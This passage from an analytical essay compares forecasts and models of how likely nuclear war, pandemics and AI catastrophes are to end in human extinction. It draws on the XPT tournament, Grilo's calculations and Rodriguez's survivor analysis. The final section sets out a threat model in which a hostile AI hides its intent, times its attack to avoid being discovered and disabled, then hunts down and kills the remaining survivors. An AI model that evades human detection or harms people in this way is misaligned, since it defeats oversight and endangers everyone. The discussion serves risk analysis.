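About 42% of the XPT's experts and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in existential risk. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect the circles the experts came from rather than what they know about AI or disease.

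This can't explain everything. As a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted, people in that community usually follow Toby Ord in rating nuclear war a minor existential risk. Yet the XPT's nuclear experts gave nuclear extinction 0.55%, over five times Ord's 0.1% for a broader outcome. A more serious problem for the shares is that the XPT's general experts on existential risk and its experts on other subjects differed fourfold on nuclear extinction, though they nearly agreed on the chance of a catastrophe. People who study existential risk may know more about how a war could kill the last survivors, or they may have chosen that work because they already found such scenarios convincing.

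Dropout narrowed the sample further, with around 51% of the experts leaving before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another commenter suggested that the experts who joined such an unusual project and stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas, and so more receptive to arguments that humanity could go extinct. This is a guess, because nobody measured the participants' personalities.

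Participants may have lacked expertise in some areas. Astral Codex Ten quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. He noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met, but he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, 59 in his case, to examine any of them thoroughly.

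### The accuracy check of 2025

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 XPT questions that resolved by mid-2025, but AI progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows are tests for language models, covering mathematics problems, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts.

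| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Being more accurate in one field does not show that the experts are also nearer the truth about extinction. They were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slower than forecast. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in only one of them.

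Across all participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of existential risk, and the most accurate quarter did not hold a distinctive view. Overall accuracy was also too low to justify deferring to the forecasters. Individuals did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the extrapolated trends.

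Thirty-eight questions are also too few to test whether people handle very small probabilities well. If each question had been about an independent event with a 1% chance, there would be a 68% chance that none of the events happened. If each event had a 0.1% chance, that would rise to 96%. A forecaster who confused 1% with 0.1% would therefore most likely have gone unnoticed.

The AI results bear mainly on C. Someone who expected slow progress and was wrong has reason to raise their probability of powerful systems, and so of an AI catastrophe, before 2100. None of the four outcomes in the table concerns whether such a catastrophe would leave survivors. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, arrives by 2070. That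 is still a third of the AI experts' figure. The catastrophe forecast would presumably rise as well, so the extinction share could rise or fall.

More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A later project suggests that such results are unlikely to settle the argument. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of an existential AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and others at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The answer to the best single question they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the two groups by about one percentage point.

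## Models of the step from mass death to extinction

A modeller can estimate how many people a catastrophe would kill and how often the remaining population would die out, instead of asking people directly how likely extinction is. Both estimates may still be guesses, but a critic can inspect and replace each one separately.

### From 410 million survivors to 5,000

In a population of 8.2 billion, the near-extinction threshold corresponds to 410 million survivors, which is 82,000 times the XPT's limit of 5,000. The table divides the drop between them into smaller steps.

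| Share of humanity dead | Survivors | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion | |
| 95% | 410 million | 18 times |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 500 times |
| 99.9997% | 26,000 | 32 times |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | 5 times |

The death tolls in the last three rows are all within 0.01 percentage points of 100%, although the first of these rows has 164 times as many survivors as the last. Even the worst recorded epidemics in single populations left a far larger share of people alive. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites the Western Abenaki of North America, who lost 98% of their people after European diseases arrived. The same loss worldwide would leave 164 million people alive.

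### Grilo's model of 2022

*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) combines Metaculus forecasts with guesses about survival. The model counts extinction after 2100 if the catastrophe that leads to it happens this century, so the 2100 deadline doesn't lower the extinction share.

Its first part is the probability of each level of loss. Metaculus users at the time gave AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology (engineered organisms) the same 9.6% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. If such a catastrophe occurred, they put the chance of it killing 95% of humanity at 75% for AI, 9% for synthetic biology and 4% for nuclear war. Grilo plotted the probability of losing at least a given share of the population and joined the points with straight lines, from 100% for a loss of zero to 0% for the loss of everyone. The probability for each cause then falls into three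 bands.

| Population loss | AI | Nuclear war | Synthetic biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 10% to 95% | 2.40% | 9.22% | 8.74% |
| 95% to 100% | 7.20% | 0.384% | 0.864% |

The second part is the chance that the survivors die out. Most of these guesses come from Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, which Rodriguez calls a first step. Rodriguez gave ranges, and Grilo took the geometric mean of each. For a catastrophe that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and severely changes the climate, the range was 1% to 10%, so the mean is √(1% × 10%), or 3.2%. For one that kills 99.99% under the same conditions, the range was 10% to 30% and the mean is 17.3%.

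If infrastructure and climate stay intact, Rodriguez expected extinction to become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to between 80,000 and 8,000. Grilo put the probability of extinction in this case at 50% if 99.9997% of people died. If 99.99% died, Grilo guessed that it would be 0.173%, a hundredth of the probability with damage to infrastructure and climate. Straight lines again join the points, and the table gives the published average for each band. The last column is the geometric mean of the other two.

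| Population loss | No damage to infrastructure or climate | Damage to both | Damage to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 0 | 0.176% | 0 |
| 10% to 95% | 0.0413% | 2.05% | 0.291% |
| 95% to 100% | 25.1% | 55.1% | 37.2% |

Finally, Grilo guessed how often each cause would do each kind of damage. An AI catastrophe has a one-quarter chance of damaging neither, one-half of damaging only one and one-quarter of damaging both. A nuclear war always damages at least one and has a one-third chance of damaging both, while a synthetic biology catastrophe never damages either.

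For AI, the sum over the three bands is

- 95% to 100% dead: 7.20% × (¼ × 25.1% + ¼ × 55.1% + ½ × 37.2%) = 7.20% × 38.7% = 2.78%
- 10% to 95% dead: 2.40% × 0.67% = 0.016%
- 0 to 10% dead: 90.4% × 0.044% = 0.040%

which comes to 2.84%. For nuclear war it is

- 95% to 100% dead: 0.384% × (⅓ × 55.1% + ⅔ × 37.2%) = 0.384% × 43.2% = 0.166%
- 10% to 95% dead: 9.22% × 0.88% = 0.081%
- 0 to 10% dead: 90.4% × 0.059% = 0.053%

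which comes to 0.299% after rounding. Synthetic biology ends up at 0.220%, nearly all of it from the top band (0.864% × 25.1%).

The three causes thus enter the model with equal chances of catastrophe, but AI comes out 9.5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Once 95% of people are dead, however, extinction is more likely in the model after nuclear war (43%) than after an AI catastrophe (39%). AI's whole lead over nuclear war comes from the Metaculus forecast that 75% of AI catastrophes would reach that point. Metaculus users later lowered this figure to 30%, which by itself would reduce AI's extinction probability in the model from 2.84% to about 1.2%.

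The Metaculus inputs are also inconsistent with each other. Grilo noticed that their 4.16% probability of near-extinction from any cause is lower than their 7.20% probability for AI alone.

### Two problems with the straight lines

The published averages for the top band, 25.1% without damage and 55.1% with damage to both, don't follow from Grilo's own points. Averaging along the lines gives about 0.22% and 13.9%. Between 95% and 99.99% dead, which is almost the entire band, the chance of extinction is at most 0.173% without damage and 17.3% with damage to both. The 55.1% is the midpoint between the probabilities at the two ends of the band (10.2% and 100%), as if the probability rose steadily from one to the other. The averages for the other two bands are correct.

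| Cause | Chance of extinction after 95% dead, published | Total extinction probability, published | Chance after 95% dead, recalculated | Total, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 39% | 2.84% | 4.4% | 0.37% |
| Nuclear war | 43% | 0.299% | 5.8% | 0.16% |
| Synthetic biology | 25% | 0.220% | 0.22% | 0.005% |

After the correction, AI is only 2.4 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and its extinction share drops from 30% to 4%. The probability of the last step is still slightly higher for nuclear war. The estimate for synthetic biology falls furthest because Grilo assumed that a synthetic biology catastrophe would not damage roads, power lines or the climate, so survivors could rely on them until very few people were left.

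The recalculated numbers still depend on a strange assumption, a straight line from 95% to 100%. The line makes every loss in that range equally likely, so only one near-extinction in 500 would leave fewer than 820,000 people. Because it reaches zero at 100%, no catastrophe in the model kills everyone outright, and humanity can go extinct only if the survivors later die out. That is reasonable for nuclear war, but for AI it leaves out a system that keeps killing people until none remain, so 0.37% is probably far too low for anyone who takes that scenario seriously.

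At the low end of the scale, the model overstates nuclear risk. The 90.4% in the lowest band includes every future without a nuclear war, but the model assumes damaged infrastructure, a damaged climate or both in all of them. Those futures contribute 0.053 percentage points, a third of the recalculated nuclear total.

### Power laws for attacks and wars

Other models start from the death tolls of past events. Small wars and attacks are common and very deadly ones are rare, and researchers have found that the decline often resembles a power law. In its simplest form, the probability that an event kills at least x people is

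P(x) = x^(−α)

where α is a positive number estimated from the record. A tenfold increase in deaths always divides the probability by the same amount, 10^α, whether the increase is from ten deaths to a hundred or from ten million to a hundred million.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took an α of 0.5 from earlier research on attacks with biological and chemical weapons. Each tenfold increase in deaths then makes an attack 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times less likely. For an attack that kills at least 5 billion people, the formula gives

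5,000,000,000^(−0.5) = 0.000014

The estimate assumes one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale would lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. The resulting extinction risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about one in 700,000.

For wars they used an α of 0.41, which gives a 0.0001 chance that a war kills at least 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are the cause in a tenth of these extreme wars, and that the chance of extinction is again 10%. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.0001 × 10% × 10% gives an extinction probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

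Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the figure for attacks is 0.011%, almost the same as the XPT superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens. This match shouldn't be treated as confirmation, because the formula sets the probability of at least one death at 1, which assumes that every attack kills somebody. The paper cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Counting one deadly attack over that period, instead of one a year, would divide the estimate by about 40.

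The 10% matters just as much. The paper mentions a world population of 7 billion, so 5 billion deaths would leave 2 billion people alive. The curve therefore covers only the chance of losing that many people, and the chance that extinction follows is a guess. In another model in the same paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from laboratory research on dangerous pathogens. A risk assessment had put the annual chance that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to include the rest of the world. They then gave each pandemic a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". This puts the annual probability of an existential catastrophe between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷.

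### Why the curve is silent about the last survivors

One could drop the 10% and extend the power law to 8.2 billion deaths. Killing everyone takes ten times as many deaths as killing a tenth of humanity, so the extinction share would be 10^(−α), which is 32% for an α of 0.5 and 39% for an α of 0.41. Going from 95% dead to 100% adds only about 5% more deaths, so the last-step share would be 0.95^α, or about 97% for either α.

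These shares don't account for how people survive. A power law fitted to deaths barely distinguishes 7.79 billion deaths from 8.2 billion, although the first leaves 410 million people alive and the second leaves nobody. It can reflect islands, food stocks or immunity only if they affected the death tolls of much smaller events in the same way. The curve also extends beyond the size of the population. As Grilo pointed out in the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, going from 8 billion deaths to 80 billion has the same probability on a power law as going from 800 million to 8 billion.

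The curve must therefore bend down before it reaches the whole population, and the estimate depends on where it bends. Grilo's post *Can a war cause human extinction?* uses annual combatant deaths in wars from 1816 to 2014, as a fraction of the world's population. The highest value on record was 0.15%. If half of all war deaths are combatants, as Grilo assumed, extinction would require a value of 50%, more than 300 times higher.

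Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of years. The best-fitting power law gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction a year, close to the 0.0124% implied by an earlier estimate from the researcher Stephen Clare. A generalised Pareto curve, which can have a maximum, fitted the data about equally well and gave a chance of exactly zero. Among the 102 best-fitting curves, the annual chance ranged from zero to 15.7%. Grilo's final estimate was the median of the 100 best-fitting curves, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, although the median of the best ten was zero.

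Averaging the curves does not resolve this, because one curve can dominate the mean. When Grilo added curves one at a time in order of fit, the first 33 all gave practically no risk and the 34th gave 0.0219% a year. This raised the mean to 6.45 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundred million times the median that Grilo preferred. Grilo thought the 34th curve should get little or no weight, but Clare thought a mean was reasonable when the models are this uncertain.

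Clare accepted that the original estimate had been too high but thought Grilo's was too low, since it implied less than one extinction-level war every 15 trillion years. Clare also doubted that one curve fits wars from every period, because globalisation and new weapons such as machine guns and bombs have changed how large a war can become. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for twenty years, told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science".

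Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, repeated the exercise with a longer record of conflict deaths, which covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilians. This time Grilo fitted power laws to smaller and smaller selections of the deadliest years. The estimated annual extinction risk was again close to Clare's 0.0124% when nearly half of all years were included, but it was 8.98 × 10⁻¹² when only the deadliest 32 were. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 14 million, although they use the same dataset and type of curve.

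Grilo prefers the second because the decline is steeper among the worst years, which is a fair reason to reject a power law fitted to mostly small conflicts. But no year in the record killed as much as 1% of humanity, so neither selection includes anything like a war that kills a tenth of humanity, let alone one that leaves only a few thousand people on scattered islands.

### Nuclear extinction at one in 170 billion

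In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (February 2024), Grilo combined the war curves with a model of nuclear famine and estimated a 5.93 × 10⁻¹² chance of nuclear extinction in a randomly chosen year between 2025 and 2050, or about one in 170 billion. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.074% by 2100 is equivalent to 9.49 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is 1.6 million times Grilo's 2024 estimate. Grilo's 2022 model had given an even higher risk than the superforecasters, 0.299% for the century.

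The famine model multiplies three numbers:

1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰

The first is the annual chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, derived from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050. The second is the chance that such a war would leave the world without enough food. Grilo estimated this with a million simulations that varied the number of detonations, the fraction aimed at cities and the soot from the fires. Published estimates of the soot produced by a given explosive yield differ by a factor of 68. A simulated war caused a global food shortage if it put at least 84 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. At that level, people would get less than 1,910 kilocalories a day even if they shared all food equally, ate the edible livestock feed and wasted nothing at home.

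The third number, one in a million, is the chance that humanity would die out after such a shortage. Grilo chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. This is hard to defend, because that lifespan implies a risk of one in a million in an average year, and the risk should be higher in a year when soot blocks the sun and food runs out worldwide. Grilo's post also cites a guess by Luke Oman, a co-author of a study of nuclear winter, that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry an extinction risk of 0.001% to 0.01%, ten to a hundred times as high as Grilo's number. Grilo considers the two compatible because 84 million tonnes would do less harm, but the 4.22% covers every simulated war above that threshold, including those that produce 150 million tonnes or more.

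Grilo then took the geometric mean of the famine result and the 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ from the war curves:

√(5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴) = 5.93 × 10⁻¹²

Taking the geometric mean lowers the famine result by a factor of 93, while an arithmetic mean of the same two numbers would only halve it. If Grilo had used the best ten war curves instead of the best hundred, the geometric mean would have been zero regardless of the famine model's result.

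Grilo and the superforecasters give similar probabilities of a nuclear catastrophe, so their extinction estimates differ mainly in how likely they think such a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. The superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is equivalent to 0.052% a year. Grilo's chance of a war that causes a global food shortage is 1.31% × 4.22%, or 0.055% a year.

| Step | XPT superforecasters | Grilo, 2024 | Ratio |
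|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe or global food shortage, per year | 0.052% | 0.055% | 0.95 |
| Extinction, given that event | 1.8% | 0.0001% | 18,000 |
| Averaging with the war curves | None | Divides by 93 | 93 |
| Extinction, per year | 9.49 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.93 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 million |

The figures in the first row nearly match, although the two events aren't identical. A war could kill a tenth of humanity with less soot than Grilo's threshold, because countries would not share food equally. The disagreement is almost entirely about what happens after a nuclear war has already become a global disaster, and how much weight past wars should have in judging that.

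Many tournament participants gave reasons that sound more like Grilo's view than like their group's median. One team noted that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer, enough to reach the survivor limit. Others could not imagine a credible war leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Grilo suspects that people tend to choose probabilities between 1% and 99% when they don't understand how something would happen. A 1% guess at one step of a calculation can make extinction look thousands of times more likely than it is. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 10% is open to the same criticism.

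But a very low estimate is fragile too. Suppose someone is 99% sure that Grilo's number is right and gives a 1% chance to the superforecasters' number. Their average is 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, 16,000 times Grilo's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that Grilo is wrong. Grilo agrees that readers should be sceptical when a model gives such a low risk, but argues that human extinction is far more extreme than the events that usually prove models wrong, such as recessions. That helps to explain why the risk should be low, but it doesn't justify near-certainty about a number whose most important factor is the lifespan of an average mammal.

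The same post puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.001% a year, 1.69 million times the nuclear figure. Grilo started from the same mammal lifespan, arguing that advanced AI would resemble a new species to which humans have had no time to adapt. The resulting one in a million was the chance of extinction in any year, whereas in the nuclear estimate it was the chance after a disaster had already happened. Grilo then raised it tenfold for unlisted considerations specific to AI, with no steps like those for detonations, soot and food supply in the nuclear estimate. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI by 2100 works out to about five times Grilo's annual rate, while their nuclear figure is 1.6 million times Grilo's. Most of the gap between the AI and nuclear risks in the post therefore comes from estimating the nuclear risk in steps and the AI risk with a single guess.

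## Why the extinction share differs between nuclear war, pandemics and AI

A single guess at the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, whether one in a million or 10%, is compatible with almost any belief about the survivors. To defend the guess, a forecaster has to explain what happens to them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, because people live in many places and circumstances, anyone predicting extinction must show why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. Evidence that a disaster would be severe is not enough. The paper is about AI, but forecasters have to meet the same demanding standard for nuclear war and disease.

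### Why scattered groups are hard to wipe out

Rodriguez, whose estimates went into Grilo's 2022 model, considered three hypothetical catastrophes. For each, she judged whether humanity would die out within about a generation if civilisation collapsed. Collapse here means that nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communication and government systems fail at the same time for more than six months.

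| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Who would probably live on | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Several tens of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | Hundreds of thousands, later perhaps tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

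In the first row, half of humanity survives the initial catastrophe but only tens of millions survive the collapse. Rodriguez considers extinction exceedingly unlikely even after this loss of roughly 99%, which is well past the near-extinction line. She also doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere with four billion people left. Someone who fears a general collapse can therefore reasonably combine a high near-extinction share with a tiny last-step share.

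Rodriguez expects survivors to live at first on leftover food and goods. This "grace period" would last one to ten years and give them time to learn to farm, hunt and fish. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and in the mildest case she thinks more than 50 million of them would keep the land, skills and supplies they need.

More than a hundred fit, well-equipped members of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Other European expeditions starved in much milder places, including Florida. These cases suggest that most city dwellers would do badly, but also show that people with local knowledge can live where outsiders can't.

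The number of separate groups matters as much as the number of people. Suppose eight million survivors live in n groups, and each group independently has a probability q of dying out. Humanity goes extinct only if every group dies out, which has probability qⁿ. Rodriguez uses a very pessimistic q of 99%.

| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | About 10⁻³⁵ |
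| 800 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

The alarming figures in the last two rows depend on the assumption that a community of 100,000 people, or even a million, has a 99% chance of dying out. Rodriguez finds this assumption implausible.

The calculation also assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that any correlation makes extinction more likely. Let c be the probability that one event reaches and kills every group. The chance of extinction is then

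c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

With 800 groups, a q of 99% and a c of 5%, this comes to 5.03%, nearly all of it from c. Local droughts, feuds and bad harvests raise q, which hardly matters when there are hundreds of groups. It matters much more whether anything can reach all the groups, and nuclear war, disease and AI differ in this respect.

Few people have closely studied how likely a global catastrophe is to cause extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. Yet she spent only five to ten hours researching the first years without food, water and power systems, relying on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. She also set aside slower routes to extinction, such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation.

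Her numbers may be too pessimistic in taking 100 to 1,000 people as the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. A smaller group might still recover. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The XPT's limit of 5,000 is well above her minimum, so an outcome that the tournament counts as extinction could still leave enough people for humanity to recover.

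### Nuclear war

The first deaths in a nuclear war would come from blast, fire and radiation. Michael Vermeer led a team at RAND, an American research organisation, that examined whether an AI could cause human extinction, and part of its answer applies to any nuclear war. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes a scenario in which an AI launches all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to kill everyone, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

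Famine is the more serious threat to people far from the targets. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains that soot that rises above the weather takes years to come down. Until then, it blocks sunlight, cools the surface and ruins harvests.

Scientists disagree about how much soot would get that high. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. According to The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a “Limited” Nuclear War*, the war between India and Pakistan would use less than 3% of the world's nuclear arsenal. Another team, led by Jon Reisner, expects less soot to form and spread, so it predicts milder effects.

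This dispute affects the probability of catastrophe much more than the probability of extinction. Two billion deaths from a regional war would be a quarter of humanity, but with much less soot the same war might kill less than the 10% needed to count as a catastrophe. Even by Xia's estimate, a Russian–American war would leave nearly three billion people alive, about seven times the near-extinction limit. Someone who expects more soot might even arrive at a lower extinction share, because regional wars that hardly anyone expects to end humanity would then count as catastrophes and raise the share's denominator.

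*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a National Academies report requested by Congress and published in June 2025, does not settle the dispute. It considers four scenarios, from a single detonation to larger exchanges, and traces the effects from the fires through the atmosphere and climate to ecosystems and society. The National Academies found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, and recommended that American agencies support systematic comparisons of the competing models.

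The assessment is of limited use for estimating extinction, partly because it leaves out radioactive fallout. The view that some people would survive fallout therefore rests on judgements such as those of RAND and Rodriguez. The committee also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is sensible for most purposes, but only the extreme cases threaten extinction.

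Geography is the main reason to expect survivors of a nuclear war. Rodriguez points out that a nuclear winter might make farming impossible in the Northern Hemisphere but not in all of the Southern Hemisphere. She expects the cooling to last a decade at most, and people could fish in the meantime or grow food by methods that depend less on warmth and rain. In the formula above, soot raises q almost everywhere but has little effect on c, because the cold is less severe in some places than in others.

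RAND's team calculated that even if an AI aimed the nuclear warheads at the most fuel-dense places on Earth, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some researchers think a few human populations would survive an impact of that size, though others consider it a real extinction threat.

The strongest objection to this argument is that RAND's calculation concerns today's arsenals, while most of the forecasts run to 2100. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. If AI made the world's industry many times larger, countries could enlarge their arsenals by a similar factor, and there might then be enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This would take an enormous new arms race, whereas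 the number of warheads has so far fallen from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023.

A war might also leave survivors exposed to another disaster. Rodriguez's worst case, with 99.99% dead, combines an especially severe nuclear winter with biological weapons. Even then, she thinks extinction is fairly unlikely, though she is unsure whether she has underestimated the later shocks. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks combined disasters are more dangerous than single ones, but still regards total extinction as "a very high bar". The superforecasters' nuclear extinction share of 1.9% is compatible with this evidence. A forecaster who gives a share of 10% or more needs to explain specifically what would kill people in the least affected regions.

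### Pandemics

Unlike soot, a disease can travel with the people who flee from it. Some people would probably still survive because of isolation, differences in susceptibility and falling transmission.

Isolation is the simplest way for some people to survive. One XPT team argued that humanity would survive even the worst biological weapon if a single uncontacted tribe stayed completely isolated. Another team estimated that about ten thousand people live in such tribes, twice the number below which the tournament counted humanity as extinct. Other communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger.

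People also differ in susceptibility, so a disease that kills most people rarely kills all of them. Even the Western Abenaki, who lost 98% of their people, were not wiped out. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could plausibly be the primary cause of human extinction.

The textbook model of an epidemic shows how falling transmission can protect people. Suppose that each infected person at first infects three others, and let u be the fraction of people who never catch the disease. In the simplest version of the model,

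u = e^(−3 × (1 − u))

which gives a u of about 6%. Even if the disease killed everyone who caught it, about 480 million people out of eight billion would be alive when it died out. That is slightly more than the near-extinction limit, before anyone has tried to hide. But the formula assumes that the living meet fewer people as the population thins. If they crowd together around the remaining food and meet as many others as before, a disease that is always fatal can keep spreading until almost nobody in the connected population is left. Isolation then has to do most of the work.

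Isolation also creates a risk over the following decades. Rodriguez thinks that most survivors of the worst case would either live in groups large enough to be viable or find one another by crossing an area about the size of England or Wales. But one of her main worries is that fear of infection would keep small groups apart, leaving each below the minimum viable population.

Deliberate design weakens all three protections. RAND's team concluded that someone could probably design pathogens with a combined lethality close to 100%, and that an AI could spread them rapidly around the world. The team saw communities that would isolate themselves as the main obstacle to extinction, and noted that a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise says that, without very substantial defences, one release of an engineered pathogen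 could kill "most people on Earth", though that could still leave hundreds of millions alive.

An attacker who could release pathogens repeatedly would be more dangerous. If an isolated community has a 90% chance of escaping each release, and the releases are independent, its chance of escaping ten of them is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An accident doesn't repeat in this way, and an attacker could continue only if they survived the pandemic and still wanted to kill the few people left.

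Williams reports that many XPT participants saw little strategic value in biological weapons, because states and terrorists can't aim them and have easier ways to kill. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want biological weapons as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill everyone. These arguments mostly concern how likely an attack is, but attackers' motives also affect its severity, because attackers who value their own lives have a reason to protect somebody. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks, wanted its several thousand members to outlive everyone else. Such a group might fail to protect its members, but it does not plan for complete extinction.

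Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making such bacteria. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they thought the bacteria would probably resist predators and bypass the immune systems of people, animals and plants, posing a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

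If the biologists are right, the usual protections would fail together, and c in the formula would rise sharply. People differ in their resistance to ordinary diseases, but that may not help if no one's immune system responds properly. An organism that lives in soil or water doesn't need people to carry it, so it would not die out as the population shrank. Keeping strangers away would not keep it out, and damage to crops and livestock would make isolation harder to sustain.

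However, nobody has made such a bacterium, and the scientists best placed to make one are among those asking for a halt. The warning is a judgement about how an untested organism would behave, and it includes no estimate of how many people would survive in sealed buildings or very cold or dry places. It is a reason to widen the range of plausible extinction shares for biotechnology, but not a basis for a new point estimate.

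XPT participants made their forecasts in 2022, before the warning about mirror life. Metaculus users have had time to respond to it, but their near-extinction share for biological catastrophes has hardly changed since late 2024. They may think mirror life is unlikely this century, or few of them may have considered it.

The scenario a forecaster imagines may also help explain the gap between the XPT groups. Someone who pictures one accidental release should give a low extinction share, perhaps close to the superforecasters' 1.25%, while someone who pictures a determined attacker with several designed pathogens could give a share closer to the biorisk experts' 33%. Participants didn't give reasons for those forecasts, so this is only a guess.

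### An AI that looks for survivors

The main argument for giving AI a high extinction share is that a hostile AI might change course when people hide from it, while soot and viruses don't. Rodriguez's scattered groups are safe as a whole because their misfortunes are mostly unrelated. If a single opponent can find them and adapt to their defences, their fates are no longer independent, and having 800 groups instead of 80 helps much less.

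Such an AI could also prevent recovery. Survivors of a nuclear winter can wait for the sky to clear, living on leftover supplies. An AI that kept its factories and power plants running would still be there ten years later, and it could destroy food stocks or attack any settlement that grew large enough to threaten it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that ten billion drones, each the size of a large beetle, would be enough to target every person alive. XPT participants who gave higher forecasts said that an advanced AI could also develop weapons nobody has thought of yet.

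An AI that planned ahead might also attack only when it expected to win. The numbers below are invented.

| | Probability of catastrophe | Probability of extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that attacks as soon as it can | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| AI that waits for a good chance | 3% | 2% | 67% |

Waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe, because people discover and disable the AI in many of the cases where it would otherwise have attacked. The extinction share therefore rises almost sevenfold, even though extinction becomes only twice as likely. A virus or warhead can't time its own attack in this way, though the people who use it sometimes can.

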